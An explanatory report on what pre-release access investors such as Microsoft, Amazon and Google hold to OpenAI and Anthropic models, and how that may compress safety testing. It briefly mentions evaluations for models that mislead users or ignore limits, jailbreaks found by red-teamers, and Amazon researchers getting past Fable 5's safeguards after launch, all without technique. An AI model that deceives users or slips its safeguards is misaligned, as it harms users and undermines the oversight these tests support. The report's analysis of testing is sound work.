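# Investors' access to frontier AI models before release, and its effect on safety testing

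## What access do investors get before a model's release, and how might it affect safety work?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both train frontier models and rely on much larger companies for money and computing power. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip maker Nvidia have each invested in one or both.

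These investors also do business with the developers they partly own. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic, rents it computers and sells Claude to its own cloud customers. The term investor-partner covers any company that holds a stake in a developer and also supplies the developer, or sells or builds on its technology.

Some investor-partners get pre-release access, which lets them use a model or study its technical details before the public can use it. This can affect safety work because developers do much of their testing for dangerous behaviour in the weeks before a launch, when an investor with products to sell may want the model soon. The same investor may also have skilled people who could help with the testing.

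### From training to launch

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns patterns from a large body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. At different points in training, the developer saves copies of the model, called "snapshots". Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them also mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Testers use such a version to see what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

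Most of the testing happens in-house. Anthropic's staff checked, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, whether it could break into software, and whether it misled users or ignored limits. Some tests come well before launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company required an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before its own staff could use GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

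Outside testers then get one or more pre-release versions. They include government institutes and research groups such as METR, which studies what AI systems can do without human help. Anthropic considers their findings when it assesses risks and decides whether to launch.

The developer has to fix what testers find. A typical finding is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Engineers can retrain the model to refuse, or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that watches the conversation and blocks harmful exchanges. Then they test again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this cycle. Red-teamers (people, and now also AI systems, that attack a model to find its weak points) looked for jailbreaks, engineers repaired the gaps, and further tests confirmed that old jailbreaks still failed. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while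 it strengthened the safeguards.

Finally, the developer weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. The release may happen in stages. For example, OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. A model may also launch through several companies at once. Anthropic offers Fable 5 on its own services and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

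### Why developers trade shares for computing power

Training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips, such as GPUs, running together for a long time. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra, one of its executives told reporters, according to Fast Company Middle East. Answering users' questions afterwards takes more chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are among the few companies that own data centres on this scale.

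The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, studied those three companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes an April 2024 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that the figure would rise towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

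A developer can pay for computing power through a compute-for-equity deal. For example, a cloud company might buy $1 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer might promise to spend $800 million of that money on the company's cloud over four years. The developer gets computers it could not otherwise afford. The cloud company keeps the shares and gets most of its cash back as revenue, an arrangement FTC staff called "circular spending". If the developer fails, the cloud company can rent the machines to somebody else, as one of the companies noted in its internal documents.

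In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic's commitment is at least four times the total Amazon offered in that round, so most of the money must come from elsewhere, such as other investors or customers who pay to use Claude. Delaying a model costs Anthropic sales and Amazon resale income, even if Amazon has no early access to it.

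An investor can own shares in a company without having any say over its launch dates. Fortune reported, citing an April 2026 filing, that Amazon's stake in Anthropic consisted of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) and nonvoting preferred stock. If Amazon has leverage over Anthropic's schedule, it more likely comes from contract terms or from Anthropic's need for Amazon's chips.

### Four kinds of access

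Pre-release access can mean anything from holding a complete copy of a model to knowing the month of its launch. An investor can do quite different things with each kind of access.

Rights to a model's weights and methods give investors the most access. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine a model's output, and methods include the training code and the techniques behind it. A company with the weights can run the model on its own servers, adjust it and, if the contract allows, sell it. With the methods, it can learn to build a competing model. Microsoft has held such rights to OpenAI's technology. This access complicates safety because some protections, such as classifiers, are separate from the weights. A company that runs the model itself has to install the developer's classifiers or supply others.

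Investors can test a model before release without receiving a copy of it. Their staff send it prompts, try to make it misbehave and report the results. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks attacking versions of it, with more than 70 experts taking part. The blogger miclchen cites this example from OpenAI's documentation in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and adds that Microsoft, as OpenAI's largest investor, was not an independent tester.

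Early use for building products may look much like safety testing from outside, but its purpose is to have a product ready on launch day. Product teams connect the model to a search engine, an office program or a voice assistant, and they need to know whether it is fast, cheap and reliable. They may come across a safety problem, though finding one is not their job. Once they have built a product around the model and announced a date, any delay is expensive.

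An investor can also learn about a developer's plans without getting access to a model. It may learn how much computing power the developer will need, or when the next model should be ready, and can then build data centres and schedule its own launches. The FTC reported that one cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". This information does not expose anyone to an unsafe model, but it can lead the investor to expect a model by a certain date, which makes a delay awkward for the developer.

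One person may have several kinds of access. FTC staff found that at least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the partner company, and one company called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. An engineer working with a developer's team could see models, methods and schedules. An investor may therefore know more than its contractual rights suggest.

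### The testing window

The testing window is the time between a near-final model being ready and its first use by anyone other than the developer and its testers. An investor's red team counts as testers, so the window stays open while they use the model. It ends once an investor's product team starts building with the model, even if the public launch is weeks away.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys the access that outside evaluators get before a model's release. Some get none, some get less than a week, and some get more than 20 business days. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and catch obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. With more time, they can build tests for the particular model, debug them and run them often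 enough to trust the results. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

Charnock and colleagues based these conclusions on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not run an experiment in which the same team tested the same model for one week and then for four, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain, though it seems hard to dispute that more time helps. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that sell advanced models in the EU, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

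Outsiders can seldom measure the whole window. METR's work on GPT-5 is among the best-documented cases. According to miclchen, METR received its first version on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and the model was released on 7 August. METR therefore had four weeks from first access to launch, but OpenAI's own testers may have started earlier, and the version of 10 July may have differed from the one the public received. Whether a model is "near-final" is a judgement, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during the last 20 business days. The end of the window is also unclear, because a private preview for a partner leaves little public trace. If a partner's engineers had begun building with GPT-5 in July, the window would have closed before METR finished, but the public dates would be the same.

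The length of time spent on safety work is also a poor measure of effort. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A month with twice the staff may well achieve more than six weeks with the usual number.

### Compression, a parallel path, or extra testers

Safety testing is compressed when a developer spends less time on it, or does less testing in the time available, than it would otherwise have chosen. One hypothesis is that investors' access to models before release causes this compression. If an investor plans a product launch around a model, the developer may feel bound to deliver on time and so shorten or skip tests that would delay it.

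The best evidence that investors' access shortens safety testing would be a schedule with six weeks of tests, a later one with three, and a message giving the investor's launch as the reason for the change. It would also help to find that models an investor was waiting for received less testing than similar models that only the developer had rights to. A short testing period alone is weak evidence, because rivals' launches push developers to hurry whether or not they have investor-partners, and automated tests can save time without making testing worse.

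It would count against the idea that investors shorten safety testing if developers without such investors had equally short testing periods, or if a developer held back a model its investor wanted. OpenAI's delay of Astra is weak evidence of the second kind. It shows that a developer with a large investor-partner can slow down, but OpenAI did not say whether any partner was waiting for the model.

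A different concern is a parallel deployment path, in which a model reaches users through an investor's products, with separate checks that can be stricter or looser than the developer's. Even with unlimited time to test, the developer could miss a problem because the investor's users have different instructions, tools and filters. FTC staff noted, for example, that Microsoft has advertised its own content filtering for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud.

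An investor's product would establish such a path if it served a model before the developer had approved its release, or ran it behind safeguards the developer had never examined. Sale through an investor's cloud would not be enough. If Anthropic's classifiers work the same way on every cloud that offers Claude, the model is subject to the same checks wherever customers buy it. The hypothesis would also be weaker if developers tested their models inside investors' products before launch. Companies that sign the European Commission's chapter agree to something close to this, since their evaluations should match how they expect people to use the model, including planned integrations into other systems.

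The opposing view is that early access makes models safer, because investor-partners have large security teams, own the computers on which tests run, and would also be embarrassed by a dangerous model. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, and Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic judged the weakness minor because less capable models could find the same software flaws. The episode shows that an investor's staff can find weaknesses that earlier testers missed, but not that pre-release access helps, since they found this one after launch.

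Evidence for this view would include a weakness that an investor reported and the developer fixed before launch, or computing power that an investor supplied specifically for safety tests. The view would be weaker if investors' red teams replaced independent evaluators, since an investor profits from the launch it is helping to judge, or if the red teams' reports came too late to change anything. A single deal could support all three views. For example, an investor's red team could be testing a model in July when the investor's product team has already promised customers an August launch.

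## What rights has Microsoft held over OpenAI's models?

Microsoft has had a licence to OpenAI's technology since 2019. It builds OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the Copilot assistants, and sells access to them through its cloud service, Azure. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that getting this technology was central to the company's willingness to invest, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

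Nadella was a witness in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission and named Microsoft as a defendant. The case made many private documents public. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of them and cautioned that they were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The main sources for the newer terms are short joint announcements by Microsoft and OpenAI. The full contracts do not appear to be public.

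The agreements refer repeatedly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and intellectual property (IP). AGI means, roughly, a system that does most paid work better than people. IP here includes the models and the methods for making them.

| | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence** | Commercial use of technology short of AGI | Use and sale of OpenAI's technology, plus "know-how" | Models and products, including those made after AGI; research IP on separate terms | Models and products; no mention of research IP |
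| **Exclusivity** | Microsoft is "preferred partner" | Exclusive, though OpenAI can sell its own technology | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| **Cloud rights** | Microsoft is exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft is exclusive cloud provider | API exclusive to Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
| **Duration** | Until AGI | Through 2030, with later models at risk if AGI comes sooner | Through 2032; research IP until AGI or 2030 | Through 2032 |
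| **Stake** | $1 billion invested, with capped returns | About $13 billion invested in total, with capped returns | About 27%, with no cap | "Major shareholder"; no percentage given |

### A licence that was to end with AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. GeekWire reported that Microsoft received a commercial licence and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. OpenAI said at the time that the licence covered "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". If Brockman described the contract accurately, Microsoft had no automatic claim to OpenAI's next model.

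The 36-page contract became public during the trial. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a copy of a news item from The Verge. Only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built such a system. Microsoft could then keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explained. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself.

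On paper, this AGI clause gave the board the unusual power to refuse its largest investor OpenAI's most capable, and perhaps most dangerous, models. The 2023 agreement seems to have made that power much harder to use. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. The company could therefore have built a system that outperformed people at most work and still had to give Microsoft access to later models for years.

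Microsoft's other rights grew in the meantime. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which it did not disclose until 2023, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest a further $10 billion. Nadella testified that over the three deals Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to make commercial products from OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could still sell that technology itself, but "exclusive" implied that OpenAI could not license it to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft (2025) confirmed in January 2025 that the contract ran through 2030 and that its rights included models and infrastructure, for use in products like Copilot.

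Microsoft also won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. In future it may place one for every ten people OpenAI employs, which would be 500 if OpenAI had 5,000 staff. Some of these Microsoft employees might well learn about an unfinished model before Microsoft could use it under the licence.

Microsoft could also block some of OpenAI's decisions. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the filings, lists approval rights over "Major Decisions" such as changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and mergers. Investors voted in proportion to their investment, and Microsoft's 85% share of the total amounted to a veto. GeekWire's examples do not include launch dates. Nadella described Microsoft's role more broadly in testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, saying the company could take part in major decisions that affected how it commercialised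 the technology. A decision to hold back a finished model might fit that description, but GeekWire recounts only one use of the right, over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

Microsoft probably had more day-to-day influence through the size of its next investment than through its veto. Mira Murati, who ran partnerships at OpenAI in 2022, testified that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told her a $100 million revenue target was important for receiving Microsoft's continued investment. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales effort and its business with large companies. The target gave OpenAI a reason to get products to market, but it is much weaker evidence about safety testing, since a company can also raise revenue by selling models it has already released.

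Microsoft stood to profit if the products sold. In a January 2023 memo to its board, the company gave a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, California Insider reported. The target was to rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it.

### The October 2025 announcement, clause by clause

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The 2019 agreement required Microsoft's approval for this, and an investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on finishing the conversion by the end of the year. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but these conditions put it in a strong position to ask for better terms.

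The companies announced the result on 28 October 2025 under the title *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same list of changes. Microsoft received about 27% of the new corporation. Its share would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

OpenAI can still declare that it has reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts now has to verify the claim. Previously, OpenAI's board had sole authority over this decision, which is worth many billions of dollars to Microsoft. The companies did not announce who would choose the panel or what evidence it would need.

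Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now last through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This reversed the central idea of the 2019 clause. If the panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity but keep its access.

The guardrails are the only safety condition in the announcement, and they seem to apply only to models made after AGI. That would exclude every model OpenAI had released by then, though the contract may have a safety condition that covers earlier models. The companies did not define the guardrails, which might be limits on what Microsoft can do with a post-AGI model, tests that OpenAI must finish before handing it over, or security rules for storing it. It is also unclear who would judge whether the guardrails were appropriate.

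Microsoft has separate, shorter-term rights to OpenAI's research IP, which the companies defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". These rights last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.

The definition of research IP includes "models intended for internal deployment or research only". If OpenAI trained a model to help its own researchers write code and never offered it to the public, Microsoft would apparently still have rights to it. Most discussion of early access concerns models headed for release, which Microsoft gets weeks or months before everyone else. Because an internal model has no public launch, the safety tests that a developer runs before one might never take place.

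The next sentence complicates this reading. "Beyond that", the companies wrote, research IP does not include a model's architecture, weights, inference code (for running it) or finetuning code (for adapting it). Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood found the terms unclear and asked whether Microsoft has rights to both research and non-research IP, but on different schedules.

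That is probably what the companies meant, but the weights of an internal model could fall under either schedule. "Beyond that" may mean that all of an internal model counts as research IP, in which case Microsoft's claim to its weights ends by 2030. Or the exclusion may apply to every model, so that only the confidential methods behind an internal model count as research IP. The weights would then fall under Microsoft's general rights, perhaps through 2032. Microsoft seems to have some claim to unreleased models on both readings.

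Microsoft keeps rights to nearly everything it needs to run and adapt an ordinary commercial model. The companies did not mention classifiers or other safeguards outside the weights, so it is unclear whether OpenAI must supply those too.

Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone declares that AGI has been reached, its models are subject to compute thresholds, presumably limits on the computing power used to train them. The companies say those thresholds are well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of 2025. Microsoft could therefore use OpenAI's methods to train its own frontier model, and would be responsible for testing it.

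OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models, stayed exclusive to Azure until AGI, except that OpenAI could offer it to US national security customers on any cloud. OpenAI could also release some models with open weights, which anyone can download, and Microsoft got no rights to OpenAI's future consumer devices.

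These clauses cover what Microsoft may have and when its rights end, but none covers when its rights to a particular model begin. Microsoft might be able to request a model as soon as training finishes, once OpenAI's safety staff have approved it, or only on launch day. This start date matters far more to the testing window than whether the licence expires in 2030 or 2032.

The announcement also does not specify which terms cover a model that OpenAI trains for release and then withholds. If the model's original purpose determines the terms, Microsoft has the same rights to it as to any commercial model. If OpenAI can reclassify it as internal, the research terms would apply.

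### April 2026: a simpler licence, with research left out

At first the companies stood by these terms. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, Microsoft published a joint statement the same day saying that nothing had changed. According to the statement, Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were the same. Azure would still host every "stateless" call to OpenAI's models (a request answered without keeping track of earlier ones), even if the call came through Amazon.

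Two months later, on 27 April, the companies ended most of that exclusivity. In *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft announced that it would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that OpenAI could license them to others and sell all its products through any cloud provider. GeekWire reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the same day that OpenAI's models would be available on Amazon's Bedrock platform within weeks. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) thought the amendment was mostly Microsoft's approval of what OpenAI was already doing.

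In exchange, Microsoft got, or at least kept, the right to have OpenAI's products on Azure before any other cloud, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide what a product needs. GeekWire and Foley both read the "and" as "or", which makes more sense, since a company that cannot support a product has no choice to make. On that reading, Microsoft can turn a product down, and OpenAI can then launch it elsewhere.

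Under this term, OpenAI releases on Azure before other clouds. As announced, the term sets no deadline for finishing a model, so OpenAI could delay a release by two months for safety tests without breaching it, as long as Azure still came first. The companies did not say how long Azure's lead should be.

The term may still require some access before release. Microsoft's engineers have to install a large model in their data centres and check that it runs before customers can use it. That work alone would not end the testing window, but building Copilot features on the same copy would. The announcement does not show whether Microsoft may build those features before launch.

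Microsoft also kept a share of OpenAI's revenue, set at 20% through 2030 and capped at an undisclosed total, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). A Microsoft executive testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, Quartz (2026) reported.

Those payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both took the phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. They are largely right, although the phrase concerns only the payments. Under the October agreement, verification of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive licence, Azure's exclusivity over the API and the revenue share. The April amendment ended the exclusivity immediately and gave the payments a fixed end date, so AGI no longer affects any of them. The October agreement had already removed the part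 of the old clause that put Microsoft's access to later models at risk.

Microsoft's rights to research IP also depended on the panel, and the April announcement does not mention them. Amendments usually leave in place whatever they do not change. If this one did, Microsoft still has rights to OpenAI's confidential methods and internal models until 2030 or a verified AGI, and the panel is still needed to verify it. But the companies also said they were simplifying the agreement, and they described a licence "for models and products", a category that was separate from research in October. They may have dropped the research rights, or kept them without the AGI condition. Both seem less likely than the rights being unchanged, mainly because Microsoft would have had little reason to give up something so valuable without asking for credit.

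The April terms appear to be the latest as of early December 2026. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) presented a revised partnership as news in late July, but the terms match April's, so the article is probably a late report of the same deal.

### What Microsoft was entitled to and what it received

A licence to a model doesn't establish what OpenAI actually gave Microsoft, since Microsoft might never have used its rights, or OpenAI might have shared more than it had to. The best evidence that OpenAI delivered a model is a text message Altman sent Musk in October 2020, just after Musk had publicly criticised Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. Altman wrote: "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", according to techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, a copy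 of The Verge's list of trial exhibits.

So OpenAI gave Microsoft a model, and probably its weights, since it is hard to see what else a "copy" would mean. Altman added that OpenAI would continue to offer API access to everyone, which suggests that outsiders could already use GPT-3. The message does not show whether Microsoft received its copy before outsiders got access.

The trial of Musk's claims against OpenAI and its executives did not settle what Microsoft's licence entitled it to. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026 after the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The delivery terms of the later contracts remain private. Microsoft used GPT-4 before its public release in 2023, but the published terms do not show whether OpenAI had to provide it by then or chose to.

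## What have Amazon, Google and other backers been promised by Anthropic and OpenAI?

Microsoft, which had invested roughly $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023, got a licence to run, adapt and sell OpenAI's models. Amazon and Google have each put more than that into Anthropic. They received shares, large contracts to supply computing power, and the ability to sell Claude through their clouds. The announcements of Amazon's deals, and press accounts of the documents Anthropic filed to sell its shares, describe no comparable licence to Claude and no right to use a Claude model before its release.

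Many of the details became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Anthropic amended the prospectus in November, and its shares began trading on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon, Google and the other business partners hold Class N stock. It has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

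The table shows the main sums at the time of the listing. Most come from the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Investor | Money invested in Anthropic | Minimum Anthropic must spend with it | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | About $18 billion | $110.0 billion, 2026–2036 | 14.6% |
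| **Google** | About $33 billion | $121.3 billion, 2026–2033 | 13.4% |
| **Microsoft** | $1 billion at the listing; up to $5 billion pledged in 2025 | $47.2 billion, 2026–2033 | About 0.1% from the listing purchase |
| **Nvidia** | $10 billion at the listing | None directly; other suppliers rent out its chips | 0.9% from the listing purchase |

Anthropic owes the minimum sums whether or not it uses the computers, so its bill stays the same even if releasing a model late reduces sales.

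### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic, of $4 billion, in September 2023. As part of the deal, Anthropic named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its primary cloud provider. The companies extended the partnership on the same terms in November 2024. Anthropic also made AWS its primary training partner and agreed to train and run future models on Trainium and Inferentia, chips that Amazon designs. By the end of 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

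The 2024 announcement promises "early access" to AWS's customers, not to Amazon itself, and only for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own data. For a period after each new Claude model came out, only AWS customers would be able to fine-tune it. Amazon did not specify how long that period would last.

This is early use of a feature of a released model, and it does not entitle Amazon's staff to use an unreleased one. Amazon's engineers may well need to work with a model before launch to have fine-tuning ready soon after, but the announcement doesn't mention this.

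The April 2026 deal, in which Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, commits Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion on AWS. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. AWS customers could already use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for models from many developers. Under the deal, they would also be able to use Anthropic's own developer platform through their AWS accounts.

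Amazon said the further $20 billion depends on "certain commercial milestones". These appear to be targets for Amazon's delivery of computing power, rather than for Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) cites an Amazon quarterly report that describes a credit facility opening as Amazon meets such targets. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, also found that Amazon's funding depends on units of capacity, though Anthropic blacked out the numbers.

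If those accounts are right, Anthropic receives the money as Amazon switches on data centres, and does not have to launch a model to get it. The money is probably meant to help Anthropic pay for the computers as they arrive. Amazon had provided $5 billion of the $20 billion by the end of June 2026. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, so it would end in May 2029.

The contracts also limit Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Amazon made its early investments through convertible notes, which it can convert into shares only while its stake is at or below 12%. Amazon could have waived this cap for the listing but chose not to. Converting all the notes would raise its stake to 23.6%.

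Amazon already holds 14.6%, which is above the 12% cap, but the cap probably uses a broader count of shares. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, and its employee share plans, Amazon's notes and other commitments could bring the total to about 18.1 billion. Amazon's current holding would be 12% of about 16.1 billion shares.

Amazon can also use Claude to build its own products. In April 2026 it said its developers and engineers had access to Claude models to improve services across its businesses. It named three products that use Claude: the coding tool Kiro, the office assistant Amazon Quick, and Amazon Connect, which runs customer-service centres. This is the closest public equivalent to Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in Copilot. But Amazon did not say whether a contract guaranteed its access, and neither company mentioned unreleased models when they announced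 the April deal.

Amazon's chip designers may know more about Anthropic's future models than Amazon's product teams do. The designers work for Annapurna Labs, an Amazon subsidiary that develops Trainium chips, and communicate with Anthropic's engineers almost every day. Anthropic gives them feedback from training Claude to help them improve the next chips. An engineer who sees how a training run uses thousands of chips could probably estimate the model's size and perhaps when it will be ready, but couldn't send it a prompt or build a product with it.

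Anthropic also uses Project Rainier, an AWS cluster with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, to build future versions of Claude, so its unreleased models are stored on Amazon's machines. Storing a customer's model does not normally entitle a cloud company to use it, but Anthropic relies on contracts and technical barriers to prevent Amazon from accessing them.

### Google and Anthropic

Nolan (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion to be paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Rijo found that the agreement lets Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic withheld the targets from the public copy.

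Google's condition puts more pressure on Anthropic than Amazon's does, because Anthropic has to earn the revenue itself. Either a popular new model or more sales of existing models would help. The same was true of OpenAI's revenue target in 2022.

Much of this money is no longer subject to conditions. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), $20 billion was still available under the agreement shortly before the listing, so Google had presumably paid the other $10 billion by then. Google also had an option, agreed in March 2026, to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price. It used the whole option in November, and the purchase counted towards the money it had already promised. Anthropic therefore got that $10 billion without having to meet the remaining conditions, which still apply to the last $10 billion.

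These sums are now small for Anthropic. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to net about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale. The $15 billion left in Amazon's facility and the $10 billion left in Google's equal about a tenth of that cash and the expected proceeds combined. Anthropic has large bills, including about $71 billion of commitments due within a year of September, but it could probably still afford to miss a revenue target.

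Anthropic would find Google's computers much harder to replace. It trains and runs Claude partly on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, the minimum Anthropic must spend with Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October prospectus to $121.3 billion a week later. Sean added that Anthropic expects to use another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, which the filing does not include in its table of obligations.

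Google's stake also has a ceiling. Nolan reported a 15% limit from court documents, and *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the figure in the November prospectus at 14.99%. Google ended up below the ceiling. If its purchase at the listing had taken it over its ownership threshold, the excess money would have gone into a note instead of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

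Google sells Claude through its Vertex AI service. None of these accounts of the deal describes a right for Google to test Claude before release, build it into Google's own products or receive its weights. Anthropic has an obvious reason to refuse such rights, because Google's Gemini competes with Claude for many of the same customers. But competition doesn't rule them out, since OpenAI gave Microsoft extensive rights even though the October 2025 terms allow Microsoft to develop rival models.

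Google, Amazon and Microsoft learn about Anthropic's business by selling Claude. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that they gain "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". Anthropic also warned that they might learn things about its operations that would help their competing products. A cloud company could therefore learn which customers want Claude and what they pay without getting an early look at the next model.

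### Microsoft, Nvidia and the other suppliers

Microsoft and Nvidia became investors in Anthropic in November 2025, pledging up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion respectively. The same month, Anthropic signed a contract for computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud from November 2026 to June 2033. The contract's minimum rose from $44.9 billion in early November to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

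At the listing, Nvidia bought $10 billion of Class N shares and Microsoft bought $1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors infers from the matching amounts that Nvidia's purchase fulfils its 2025 pledge. It is less clear how much of Microsoft's pledge remains.

Azure customers can use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service. The reports describe no right for Microsoft or Nvidia to see Claude before release or to hold its weights, so Microsoft's known position at Anthropic is much weaker than at OpenAI. Nvidia designs the chips that some versions of Claude run on, so it would have a technical reason to want early information, but a chip maker can learn a good deal from a customer's workload without having the model.

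Four more suppliers bought shares in November: AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. AMD paid $2.5 billion at the listing, which counts towards the $5 billion.

Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom thus has a strong stake in Anthropic's ability to pay, and both suppliers gain when more chips arrive. The reported terms do not link either supplier's money to the launch of a particular model.

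### Amazon and OpenAI

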